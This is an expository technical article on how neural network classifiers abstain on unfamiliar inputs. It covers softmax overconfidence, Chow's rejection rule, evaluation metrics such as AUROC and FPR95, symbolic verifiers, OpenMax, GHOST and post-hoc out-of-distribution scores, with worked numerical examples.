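# How neural networks reject unfamiliar inputs, and what symbolic checks add

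## What it means for a neural network to reject an input

A neural network classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Engineers train it on labelled examples, such as photographs of cats, dogs and horses, by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. A classifier rejects an input, or abstains, when it returns no answer for it. An ordinary classifier cannot do this, so it returns "cat", "dog" or "horse" for any photograph, even one of a truck. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can abstain, treats this as a drawback in fields such as medical diagnosis, where a doubtful case could go to a human expert instead.

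The ordinary design relies on every input in use coming from the same distribution as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The paper's example of an OOD input is a selfie uploaded to a food classifier.

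### Why a classifier always picks a class

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the three-class network receives the photograph of the truck and produces logits of 4.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.5 for horse. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, so the probabilities are about 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028, and the program returns "cat" with 93% confidence. Because the three probabilities sum to one, the largest is always at least one third, and a program that returns the most probable class will return cat, dog or horse for any input.

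Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 7 from each one gives −3, −6 and −6.5, and the probabilities stay the same. The 0.926 therefore measures how far the logit for "cat" is above those for "dog" and "horse", not how much the picture resembles a cat.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91% when given random noise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general result for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. When almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, the logits eventually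 grow in proportion to the multiplier, the gaps between them grow too, and the top probability approaches one. Doubling the truck's logits already raises the probability of "cat" from 0.926 to 0.997. Rejecting low-confidence outputs cannot catch such inputs. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. The same paper shows that radial basis function networks, an older design that scores inputs by their distance from stored examples, behave differently and give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

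### Three reasons to return no answer

An input may be ambiguous between known classes. A hastily handwritten digit can look as much like a 4 as a 9, and more training data will not help if the image does not contain enough information to tell which it is. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstaining on such inputs ambiguity rejection. They also use the term when the model is too simple for the true pattern, for example when it draws a straight boundary between classes that only a curve can separate.

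An input may instead belong to no known class, as when someone gives the digit classifier a letter K. Hendrickx and colleagues call rejecting such inputs novelty rejection, and the causes they list include broken sensors, inputs built to mislead the classifier, and changes in the world since training. The top softmax probability is a weaker guide here than for a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Such a digit tends to split the probability between two classes, but a K may fall well inside the region the classifier assigns to one class and get a high probability.

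Language models add a further case, in which a question is clear and has one right answer but the model lacks the knowledge to give it. The wording of such a question need not look unusual, as when someone asks for the name of a particular village's postmaster in 1931. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, organises the subject by the query, the model and human values. Missing knowledge belongs under the model, while human values cover refusals of, for example, harmful requests that the model might be able to answer.

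### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

Yang and colleagues separate two ways in which inputs can depart from the training data. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to no known class, like the truck. Under covariate shift, the class is known but the input looks different, like a cartoon of a cat when all the training cats were photographs. Most work on OOD detection aims to reject only semantic shift and leaves covariate shift to the classifier, since a blurry photo of a dog should still be classified as a dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of benchmarks, therefore counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as in-distribution. This convention does not suit every purpose. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification, where developers may want a model to decline anything that departs from its training data. Open-set recognition,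 which classifies inputs from known classes and rejects inputs from classes never seen in training, also deals with semantic shift.

Benchmarks also grade OOD inputs by difficulty. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the suite, near-OOD data sets have only semantic shift, while far-OOD data sets also have obvious covariate shift. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, near-OOD images include photographs of other objects from the related set CIFAR-100, and far-OOD images include handwritten digits and textures. Near and far are harder to separate for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection whose usual version has 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD data sets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors did on them.

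### Chow's rule

For ambiguous inputs, an exact rule determines how sure a classifier should be before it answers. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it for any number of classes. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of $c$, with $c$ below one half. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1 - p$, so rejecting has the lower expected loss whenever $p$ is below $1 - c$.

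With a penalty of 0.2 for a rejection and 1 for an error, the system should answer only when the top probability reaches the threshold of 0.8. (At exactly 0.8, the two options have the same expected penalty.) For 100 inputs with a top probability of 0.7, answering them all would produce about 30 errors and a total penalty of about 30, while rejecting them all would give a penalty of 20. At a top probability of 0.9, answering is better because its total penalty falls to about 10, while the penalty for rejecting stays at 20.

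The $p$ in this rule is the true probability of the class given the input, and a softmax output is only an estimate of it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that deep networks often estimate it badly. Their method avoids estimating $p$, since the rule depends only on whether $p$ is above $1 - c$. They train one yes-or-no classifier per class and weight its two kinds of error so that "yes" is the better output only when $p$ is above this threshold.

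Better estimates would not obviously help with the truck, though. Its score of 0.926 is well above the threshold of 0.8. Softmax estimates the probability of "cat" given that the picture shows a cat, a dog or a horse, and that probability has no sensible value for a picture of a truck.

### Measuring what a system answers and what it lets through

Costs are often hard to fix. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine putting a price on an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They work with two measured quantities instead. Their selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier and a gate that either lets its answer through or withholds it. The answer rate is the share of inputs that the system answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among those. If a system receives 1,000 inputs, answers 800 and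 gets 16 of these wrong, its answer rate is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. (Geifman and El-Yaniv call the answer rate "coverage", and so do many later papers, among them *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026). Coverage has a different meaning for verifiers, below.)

Lowering the error rate means answering fewer inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv started with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of CIFAR-10 images and withheld every answer whose top softmax probability fell below a threshold. With the threshold set for a target error of 5%, the system answered 96.0% of the test images and got 4.9% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% and got 0.9% of those wrong. Their method gives a statistical guarantee of meeting the target, but only for inputs from the same distribution as the data used to set the threshold. The test images all came from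 CIFAR-10 too, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar inputs, such as a truck shown to a network trained only on cats, dogs and horses.

To test OOD detection, researchers mix in-distribution and OOD inputs and give each one an outlier score, such as one minus the top softmax probability. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting one half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three in-distribution inputs score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

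AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment, it was 0.90 even though the noise images received 91% confidence on average, because real digits usually received more. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.85 for the same softmax score on far-OOD images and 0.76 on near-OOD images. Some gap was expected, since they had sorted the data sets by difficulty.

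AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a deployed system has to use one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines it this way, but some papers swap the roles of the two kinds of input. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, and *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on graph data, set the threshold to catch 95% of abnormal inputs and report the share of normal inputs flagged by mistake.

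The swap can change the number a lot. If a detector scores 90% of OOD inputs above every in-distribution input and the other 10% below every one, its FPR95 is 10% in the first sense but 100% in the swapped sense. Catching 95% of the OOD inputs would require flagging every in-distribution input too.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are. What an operator experiences depends on it heavily. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 1% of them OOD, at a system that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs and has an FPR95 of 60%:

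| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| OOD | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 9,465 | 535 | 10,000 |

Sixty of the 100 OOD inputs pass. Only 40 of the 535 rejected inputs (7.5%) are OOD, so a reviewer would see about twelve in-distribution inputs for each OOD one. If half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the same detector at the same threshold would reject 250 in-distribution inputs and 2,000 OOD inputs, and 89% of its rejections would be OOD.

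Published tests tend to resemble the second situation. OOD images made up between 48% and 80% of the mixtures in Hendrycks and Gimpel's image tests. They knew of this problem and added a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. This area falls as OOD inputs become rarer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports it separately for each proportion of OOD inputs, which seems the right practice.

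Some of the 495 rejected familiar inputs may be ones the classifier would have gotten wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that misclassified inputs also tend to have lower top probabilities, so a softmax threshold stops some ordinary errors.

### Judging the input or checking the answer

All the scores above are based on statistical signals, and none tests whether the answer is right. Some systems use a filter to reject inputs before they reach the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter saves computation but typically catches only novel inputs, because a rejector needs information from the classifier to recognise ambiguous ones.

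The other way to reject an input is to let the network propose an answer and then check it with a separate procedure. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining neural networks with symbolic programs (those that work on explicit symbols and rules), describes this loop. A neural proposer generates a candidate, and a symbolic verifier tests it against the stated constraints and lists any violations, which the proposer can use to try again. If the attempts fail, a conventional solver takes over. Many tasks have no such solver, and for those a propose-and-verify system abstains when no candidate passes.

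In Sudoku, the verifier checks that no digit repeats in any row, column or three-by-three box. It accepts a correct grid even if the puzzle is very unusual, and rejects a wrong grid even if the puzzle is so ordinary that a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag it.

How reliable a pass is depends on the verifier. A sound verifier never accepts an answer that violates its specification. Test suites for computer programs are usually not sound. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) gives the example of a program that should decide whether a number is prime, where the only test checks that it returns "true" for 3. A program that returns "true" for every number would pass, which is a false accept.

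A complete verifier never rejects a right answer. A checker that compares text with an answer key of "0.5" is not complete, because it will reject "1/2", which is a false reject. A verifier may also reach no verdict. *FAME* (2026), which concerns proofs about neural networks, describes verifiers that calculate with safe but loose bounds. If $x$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, bounding the two terms of $x - x$ separately gives a range from −1 to 1, so the verifier cannot confirm that $x - x$ is below 0.5, although it is always 0. *Quokka* (2025), which uses language models to help prove programs correct, also counts timeouts as "unknown". Soundness does not cover answers that a system returns without a verdict.

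Verifier coverage is the share of cases, or of the ways an answer can be wrong, that a verifier can judge correctly. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a mathematics problem whose full answer was 0 and 2. The system proposed only 2, and the verifier passed it because substituting 2 into the problem worked. Substitution can detect wrong values but not missing ones. The check correctly showed that 2 is a solution, but the user had presumably asked for all solutions.

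Finally, the verifier works on symbols, and a grounding error is a mistake in translating the input into those symbols. *Casper* (2026) includes an experiment on Sudoku boards whose clues are images of handwritten digits, about 36 to a board, which an image network must read first. If the network reads a 7 as a 1 and the altered clues still allow a full grid, a sound and complete Sudoku checker will accept a correct solution to the wrong puzzle. A network that reads 99% of digits correctly would get all 36 right on only about 70% of boards, assuming its mistakes are independent.

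## OpenMax: adding an "unknown" option to an image classifier

OpenMax replaces the softmax function at the end of a trained image classifier. It adds an "unknown" class and moves part of the highest-scoring classes' scores to it when an image looks unlike their training examples. Bendale and Boult (2016) introduced it in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, building on a definition of open-set recognition that Boult and others published three years earlier.

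### Open-space risk

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues gave that definition, the first formal one, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They started with the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that in its simplest form separates two groups with a flat boundary. If engineers train one to tell dogs from frogs and birds, it labels everything on one side of the boundary "dog", however far it is from any dog in the training data. A raccoon can fall on that side and be labeled "dog", even though the training data included no raccoons.

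Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training examples open space. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, let $\mathcal{O}$ be the open space, and let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples. The open-space risk is the share of the recognised region that lies in open space:

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

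The definition does not specify what counts as far. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, describes a later version in which open space is everything outside balls of a fixed radius around the training examples. Suppose each image has a single feature, ranging from −100 to 100. The training images of dogs have closely spaced values between 2 and 10, and the radius is 2, so everything from 0 to 12 counts as near. A classifier that answers "dog" for everything above 0 covers 100 units, of which 88 are in open space, so its open-space risk is 0.88. If it answers "dog" only between 0 and 15, 3 of the 15 units are in open space and the risk is 0.2.

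A classifier could get a low open-space risk by recognising almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise the sum of this risk and the error on the training data. Their classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first and labels an input "dog" only if it falls in the slab between them. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that this slab is still infinitely long when there are two or more features. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), a survey, describes the next step, a model in which the probability of belonging to a class falls as a point moves away from the known data. OpenMax applies this idea to deep networks.

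### How OpenMax revises the scores

OpenMax uses the full list of logits, which Bendale and Boult call the activation vector. A network with 1,000 classes produces 1,000 logits, and their pattern contains information that the top score alone does not. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. A fooling image, which a program generates to get a high score for one class, usually doesn't raise the scores for related classes in the same pattern.

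Before use, OpenMax needs a model of each class. It takes the training images of the class that the network classified correctly and averages their activation vectors, which gives the mean activation vector. It then computes the distance of each of these images from the mean and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the largest 20 in the ImageNet experiment). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, supplies this type of curve. The fit gives a cumulative probability for any distance $d$ above a starting point $\tau$:

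$$F(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}}$$

$F$ is zero below $\tau$ and rises towards one above it. Bendale and Boult treat $F$ as the probability that the image is an outlier for the class. Each class has its own $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ because some classes are more varied than others.

When a new image arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and revises the top $\alpha$ of them. The class at rank $i$ keeps a fraction $w_i$ of its score:

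$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from the image to that class's mean. The fraction in front of $F_i$ makes the correction strongest for the top class. (The paper's algorithm box prints the complement of $F$ at this step, but the text uses $F$, and only $F$ makes the weight fall with distance.) The score removed from the other classes is added to the "unknown" class, so the total stays the same. A softmax over all the classes, including "unknown", then gives the probabilities.

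Take a ten-class network that has never seen a truck, with $\alpha = 10$. It scores a photograph of a truck 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse, and the other seven scores are too low to matter. Suppose that the cat class has $\tau = 10$, $\lambda = 4$ and $\kappa = 2$, and that the truck lies at a distance of 14.9 from the cat mean. Then $F$ is about 0.78 and the weight for cat is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.78$, or about 0.3. With weights of 0.9 for dog and 1 for horse, the calculation runs as follows:

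| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 6 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Softmax probability | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% | none |
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | none |
| Revised score | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 4.4 |
| OpenMax probability | 6.3% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 84.6% |

The 4.4 is 4.2 from cat plus 0.2 from dog. The weights for dog and horse are high to keep the arithmetic simple. A truck would usually be far from those means too, so "unknown" would gain more. If the image were 12 from the cat mean, the weight for cat would be 0.8 and the network would still answer "cat", with a probability of about 90%.

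OpenMax also rejects an image when its highest probability is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. Bendale and Boult keep this second test because a fish from an unseen but related species may give a vector close to the hammerhead mean but with lower scores. They suggest choosing $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ and the number of distances in the fit by testing different values on training images and a sample of images from unknown classes, so the method needs some examples of what it should reject.

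The multiplication also assumes that the leading scores are positive. Lowering every logit by 10, in training and in use, leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but a weight of 0.3 then raises the cat score from −4 to −1.2. With the same three weights, the network would classify the truck as a cat with a probability of about 91%. Leading logits are usually positive in practice, but softmax training doesn't ensure this.

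### What the theorem guarantees

Under softmax, the region in which a network confidently classifies inputs as "cat" has no outer limit. Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax bounds the open-space risk, essentially because the outlier probability rises with distance from the class mean.

The distances in this theorem are between activation vectors, not images. If a network maps a picture of an unknown animal to a vector near the cat mean, that vector is not in open space, and OpenMax may accept the picture without violating the theorem. The guarantee therefore limits the region of accepted vectors but does not limit how often images from unknown classes are mapped into it.

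Bendale and Boult acknowledge a related weakness with adversarial images, photographs with nearly invisible changes that make a network misclassify them. They expect OpenMax to fail when the false class is close to the true one, as when a hammerhead is misclassified as a great white shark. In an example with a more distant false class, the changes made the network label a hammerhead "scuba diver". OpenMax rejected that image, giving "unknown" a probability of 0.49, and after slight blurring it accepted the image as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79.

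### The ImageNet experiment

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 2012. The test set had 80,000 images: 50,000 validation images from the known classes, 15,000 photographs from about 360 categories that ImageNet had used in 2010 and later dropped, and 15,000 fooling images.

With the best threshold for each method, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a softmax threshold, or 4.3% of the test set. It handled 9,847 more correctly than AlexNet with no reject option. AlexNet alone classifies about 28,550 validation images correctly (about 57.1%) and gets all 30,000 unknown images wrong, so OpenMax's total was roughly 38,400 out of 80,000, or 48%.

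OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, and a 1-vs-set machine trained on the same activation vectors reached 0.407. The F-measure is a score between 0 and 1 that here rises with right answers on known classes and falls with wrong answers and accepted unknown images.

The mixture of test images probably made OpenMax look better than it would on real photographs alone. Half of the unknown images were fooling images, where OpenMax helps most. One fooling image had a softmax probability of 1.00 for "baseball", which OpenMax cut to 0.00. For a photograph of rocks, an unseen class, OpenMax raised the probability of "baseball" from 0.15 to 0.17, and a softmax threshold of 0.2 would already have rejected the image. The gain of 3,450 images covers both kinds, so it does not show how much OpenMax helps with real photographs of unseen things. Three years later, Boult and colleagues still judged the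 available techniques insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks (*Learning and the Unknown*, 2019).

### Better classifiers also reject better

Many open-set methods followed, and most reported large gains over a softmax threshold. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked how much of these gains came from the methods and how much from better training of the underlying network. They compared closed-set accuracy, which is accuracy on the known classes, with the AUROC for telling known from unseen classes.

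On the standard small benchmarks, researchers train a network on some classes of a data set and use others as the unknowns. TinyImageNet, the hardest benchmark, has 20 known and 180 unseen classes. Across these benchmarks and three training methods, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC. On full ImageNet, across networks of very different designs, the correlation was 0.88 when the unseen classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

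A correlation could have other causes, so their training experiment is the stronger evidence. They improved only the training of the ordinary classifier, with more epochs, more varied distortions of the training images and softened labels. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC of its softmax score rose from the previously published 0.577 to 0.827. Switching from the top softmax probability to the top logit, which keeps the overall score level that softmax discards, raised it to 0.830. The leading specialised method, ARPL+CS, trains the network to keep known classes away from learned points that stand for "not this class", and also generates artificial confusing examples. Its published AUROC was 0.782, which rose to 0.825 with the same improved training. Averaged over all six benchmarks, it then differed from the ordinary classifier by only 0.03 percentage points.

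As an explanation, Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks may also be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Low confidence would then be a better sign of an unseen class. But calibration concerns inputs from known classes, so this assumes that confidence is also informative for unseen ones. That assumption can fail, as with the truck that received a softmax probability of 97.6% for "cat".

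Vaze and colleagues also found that the benchmarks had been measuring difficulty in the wrong way. Scheirer and colleagues had proposed a measure called openness, which depends only on the numbers of known and unseen classes. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of unseen ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000, the AUROC fell by only about 0.6 percentage points. Choosing unseen classes closer in meaning to the known ones lowered it by 5 to 6 points. For photographs of birds, they defined closeness by 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour.

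### Open-set and OOD methods on shared benchmarks

Open-set methods and OOD detectors developed mostly in separate literatures, with separate tests. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tested both on the same data. It compared ordinary training with ARPL+CS and with outlier exposure, an OOD method that trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees images from a large, unrelated set. The AUROCs below all use the top logit as the score. The last two columns show results for easy and hard unseen classes, respectively.

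| Training | Small OOD tests, average | Small open-set tests, average | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.88 / 0.79 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.75 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.74 |

Outlier exposure was clearly the best method on the small tests, but on the larger ones it gained little on ImageNet and was the worst on birds. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra images used in training. For the small tests, these were 300,000 random images that lay close to the test outliers in the network's feature space, so the network had trained on similar inputs. For the large tests, they tried photographs of places and a general collection of 15 million web images, but neither matched the test outliers as well. An operator who knows roughly what unfamiliar inputs will look like can expect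 outlier exposure to help, but open-set recognition is meant for cases where this is unknown.

On the small data sets, training methods with higher accuracy also detected OOD images better, but on the large ones they detected them worse, so accuracy alone is an unsafe way to choose a rejector. This does not necessarily contradict the link Vaze and colleagues found between accuracy and rejection. They compared network designs on unseen classes, while this comparison is between training methods and includes images with covariate shift.

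The two studies imply that a new specialised training method has to beat an ordinary classifier trained with equal care, and that papers need to report closed-set accuracy so that readers can check this. Neither study included OpenMax in its main comparisons, so they provide only indirect evidence about it. Most of the evidence comes from photographs, as *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) notes in its review of the field.

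### Replacing the extreme-value fit

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenMax directly in *GHOST*, a paper that Boult co-wrote. They cite a large 2024 evaluation in which OpenMax did worse than some simple baselines. They attribute its weakness partly to the Weibull fit, which relies on a few extreme distances, so a single mislabelled training image can dominate it. Tuning also takes a lot of effort, and reducing a whole vector to one distance discards information about which features are unusual.

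GHOST keeps the per-class model but drops the extreme values. For each class it computes the mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ of every feature $\varphi_d$ in the layer that feeds the logits, using all correctly classified training images. For a new image it adds up the deviations from the predicted class, each in units of its standard deviation, and divides the top logit $z$ by the sum:

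$$\gamma = \frac{z}{s}, \qquad s = \sum_d \frac{|\varphi_d - \mu_d|}{\sigma_d}$$

GHOST rejects images with a low score $\gamma$. Suppose a class has two features with means 5 and 1 and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. An image at (7, 1) is 2 units from the mean, and $s$ is 2. An image at (6, 1.5) is only about 1.1 units away, but its second feature is five standard deviations from its mean, so $s$ is 6. If both images have a top logit of 6, their $\gamma$ values are 3 and 1, so GHOST is more likely to reject the nearer image.

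Rabinowitz and colleagues tested GHOST on several networks trained on ImageNet, with four sets of unknown images, and report statistically significant improvements in AUROC and FPR95 over earlier methods. GHOST needs no retraining, so it can use a more accurate classifier as soon as one is available. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to animal photographs. They compare the softmax probabilities with a second set based on distances to the class means, and use the agreement between the two to decide whether the animal is known.

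The GHOST experiments also show a problem that AUROC does not reveal. Raising the threshold to reject more unknown images also makes the network reject more known ones, and this affects some classes more than others. With a softmax threshold, the share of correct answers fell steeply for the hardest tenth of the classes. GHOST reduced this difference, but it still applies one threshold to all classes. An operator who looks only at the overall answer rate would not notice that the system had almost stopped recognising some classes.

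## Scoring unfamiliar images with an ImageNet classifier

Many rejection methods leave a trained classifier unchanged and compute one extra number from it for each image. This number is a post-hoc outlier score, and the program rejects the image if the score passes a threshold. GHOST works this way, and so do dozens of other methods. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compare 21 of them. The methods differ mainly in what they read from the network: the logits, the feature vector in the layer before them, or both. In the formulas below, a higher score means a less familiar image. (Many papers use the opposite sign.)

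### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the familiar one minus the top softmax probability, which the literature calls maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel relied on networks' tendency to be less confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a hard-to-beat baseline. According to *Igeood* (2022), one weakness is that softmax outputs are usually "spiky", with one class receiving nearly all the probability.

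ODIN, a method from 2017, changes MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, and it alters the image slightly before scoring it:

$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{z_k(\tilde{x})/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\tilde{x})/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x; T)\big)$$

At the usual temperature of 1, the top probability depends mostly on the closest rival class. At a high temperature, it depends on how far the top logit is above the average. For example, at $T = 1$, an image with logits (10, 8.5, 0) has a top probability of 0.82 and one with logits (10, 7.5, 7.5) has 0.86, so the first looks less familiar. At $T = 10$, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.39, so the second looks less familiar. The second formula changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability. This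 helps if the change raises the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

MSP and ODIN both ignore the overall level of the logits. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), keeps it:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Suppose one image has logits (2, 1, 0) and another has (12, 11, 10). Both have a top probability of 0.665, but their energies are −2.41 and −12.41, so the first image is much less familiar by the energy score. The two scores are related by $\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} + E$, which gives 2 − 2.41 = −0.41 for the first image and 12 − 12.41 = −0.41 for the second. The results match because the second image's top logit is 10 higher and its energy is 10 lower.

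Ordinary training does not force the level of the logits to indicate whether an image is familiar, since the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Familiar images often get higher logits, but this is an empirical regularity that can fail.

### Scores from the features

Like GHOST, the Mahalanobis score uses the features in the layer that feeds the logits. It measures the distance from an image's feature vector $\varphi(x)$ to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$:

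$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (\varphi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\varphi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies in the training data and which features vary together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An image that is 1 above the mean on both has a score of about 1.05. An image that is 1 above the mean on one and 1 below it on the other is just as far from the mean by ordinary distance, but its score is 20 because that combination is rare in training.

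This score treats each class as a single cloud of points. The k-nearest-neighbour score (kNN) drops that assumption. It rescales every feature vector to length one, written $\hat\varphi$, and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest training vector:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \hat{\varphi}(x) - \hat{\varphi}_{(k)} \rVert$$

The program has to store training vectors and search them for each new image.

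ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. It first finds the main directions in which the training features vary. For a new image it measures $r$, the length of the part of $\varphi(x)$ that lies outside these directions, and turns it into a logit for one extra class. The score is the softmax probability of that class:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r}}{e^{\alpha r} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

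The constant $\alpha$ puts the extra logit on the same scale as the largest real logits. With real logits (2, 1, 0) and an extra logit of 3, the score is 0.64. The log-odds of the extra class are $\alpha r + E(x)$, so ViM amounts to the energy score plus a penalty for unusual features. Like OpenMax, ViM adds an "unknown" class, but it doesn't require fitting a Weibull distribution.

### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

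Outlier exposure, the method that did best on Wang and colleagues' small tests, changes the training itself. Its loss adds a second term for the images from an unrelated set:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\, \ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\, \ell(f(x'), u)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, $u$ is the uniform distribution over the known classes, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the second term (a different constant from the $\alpha$ in ViM). For the three-class network that gave a truck probabilities of 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028, the loss on the truck would be about 2.24. The minimum is 1.10, which the network reaches by giving each class a probability of one third. After training, the program uses an ordinary score such as MSP.

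### Label uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this whole family of methods has a flaw that better formulas cannot fix. A classifier is trained to tell its own classes apart, which gives it no reason to learn to recognize images from other distributions.

For scores based on logits, Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class is right, from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the image belongs to the training distribution at all. Bayes' rule shows what the second depends on. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of the two kinds of image, then

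$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{in-distribution} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{(1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The softmax probabilities can be concentrated on a few classes or spread evenly, whatever this ratio is. Only the truck is unfamiliar, even though its label uncertainty is low and that of the digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is high. Generative density models don't supply the ratio either, because they estimate only $p_{\text{in}}$.

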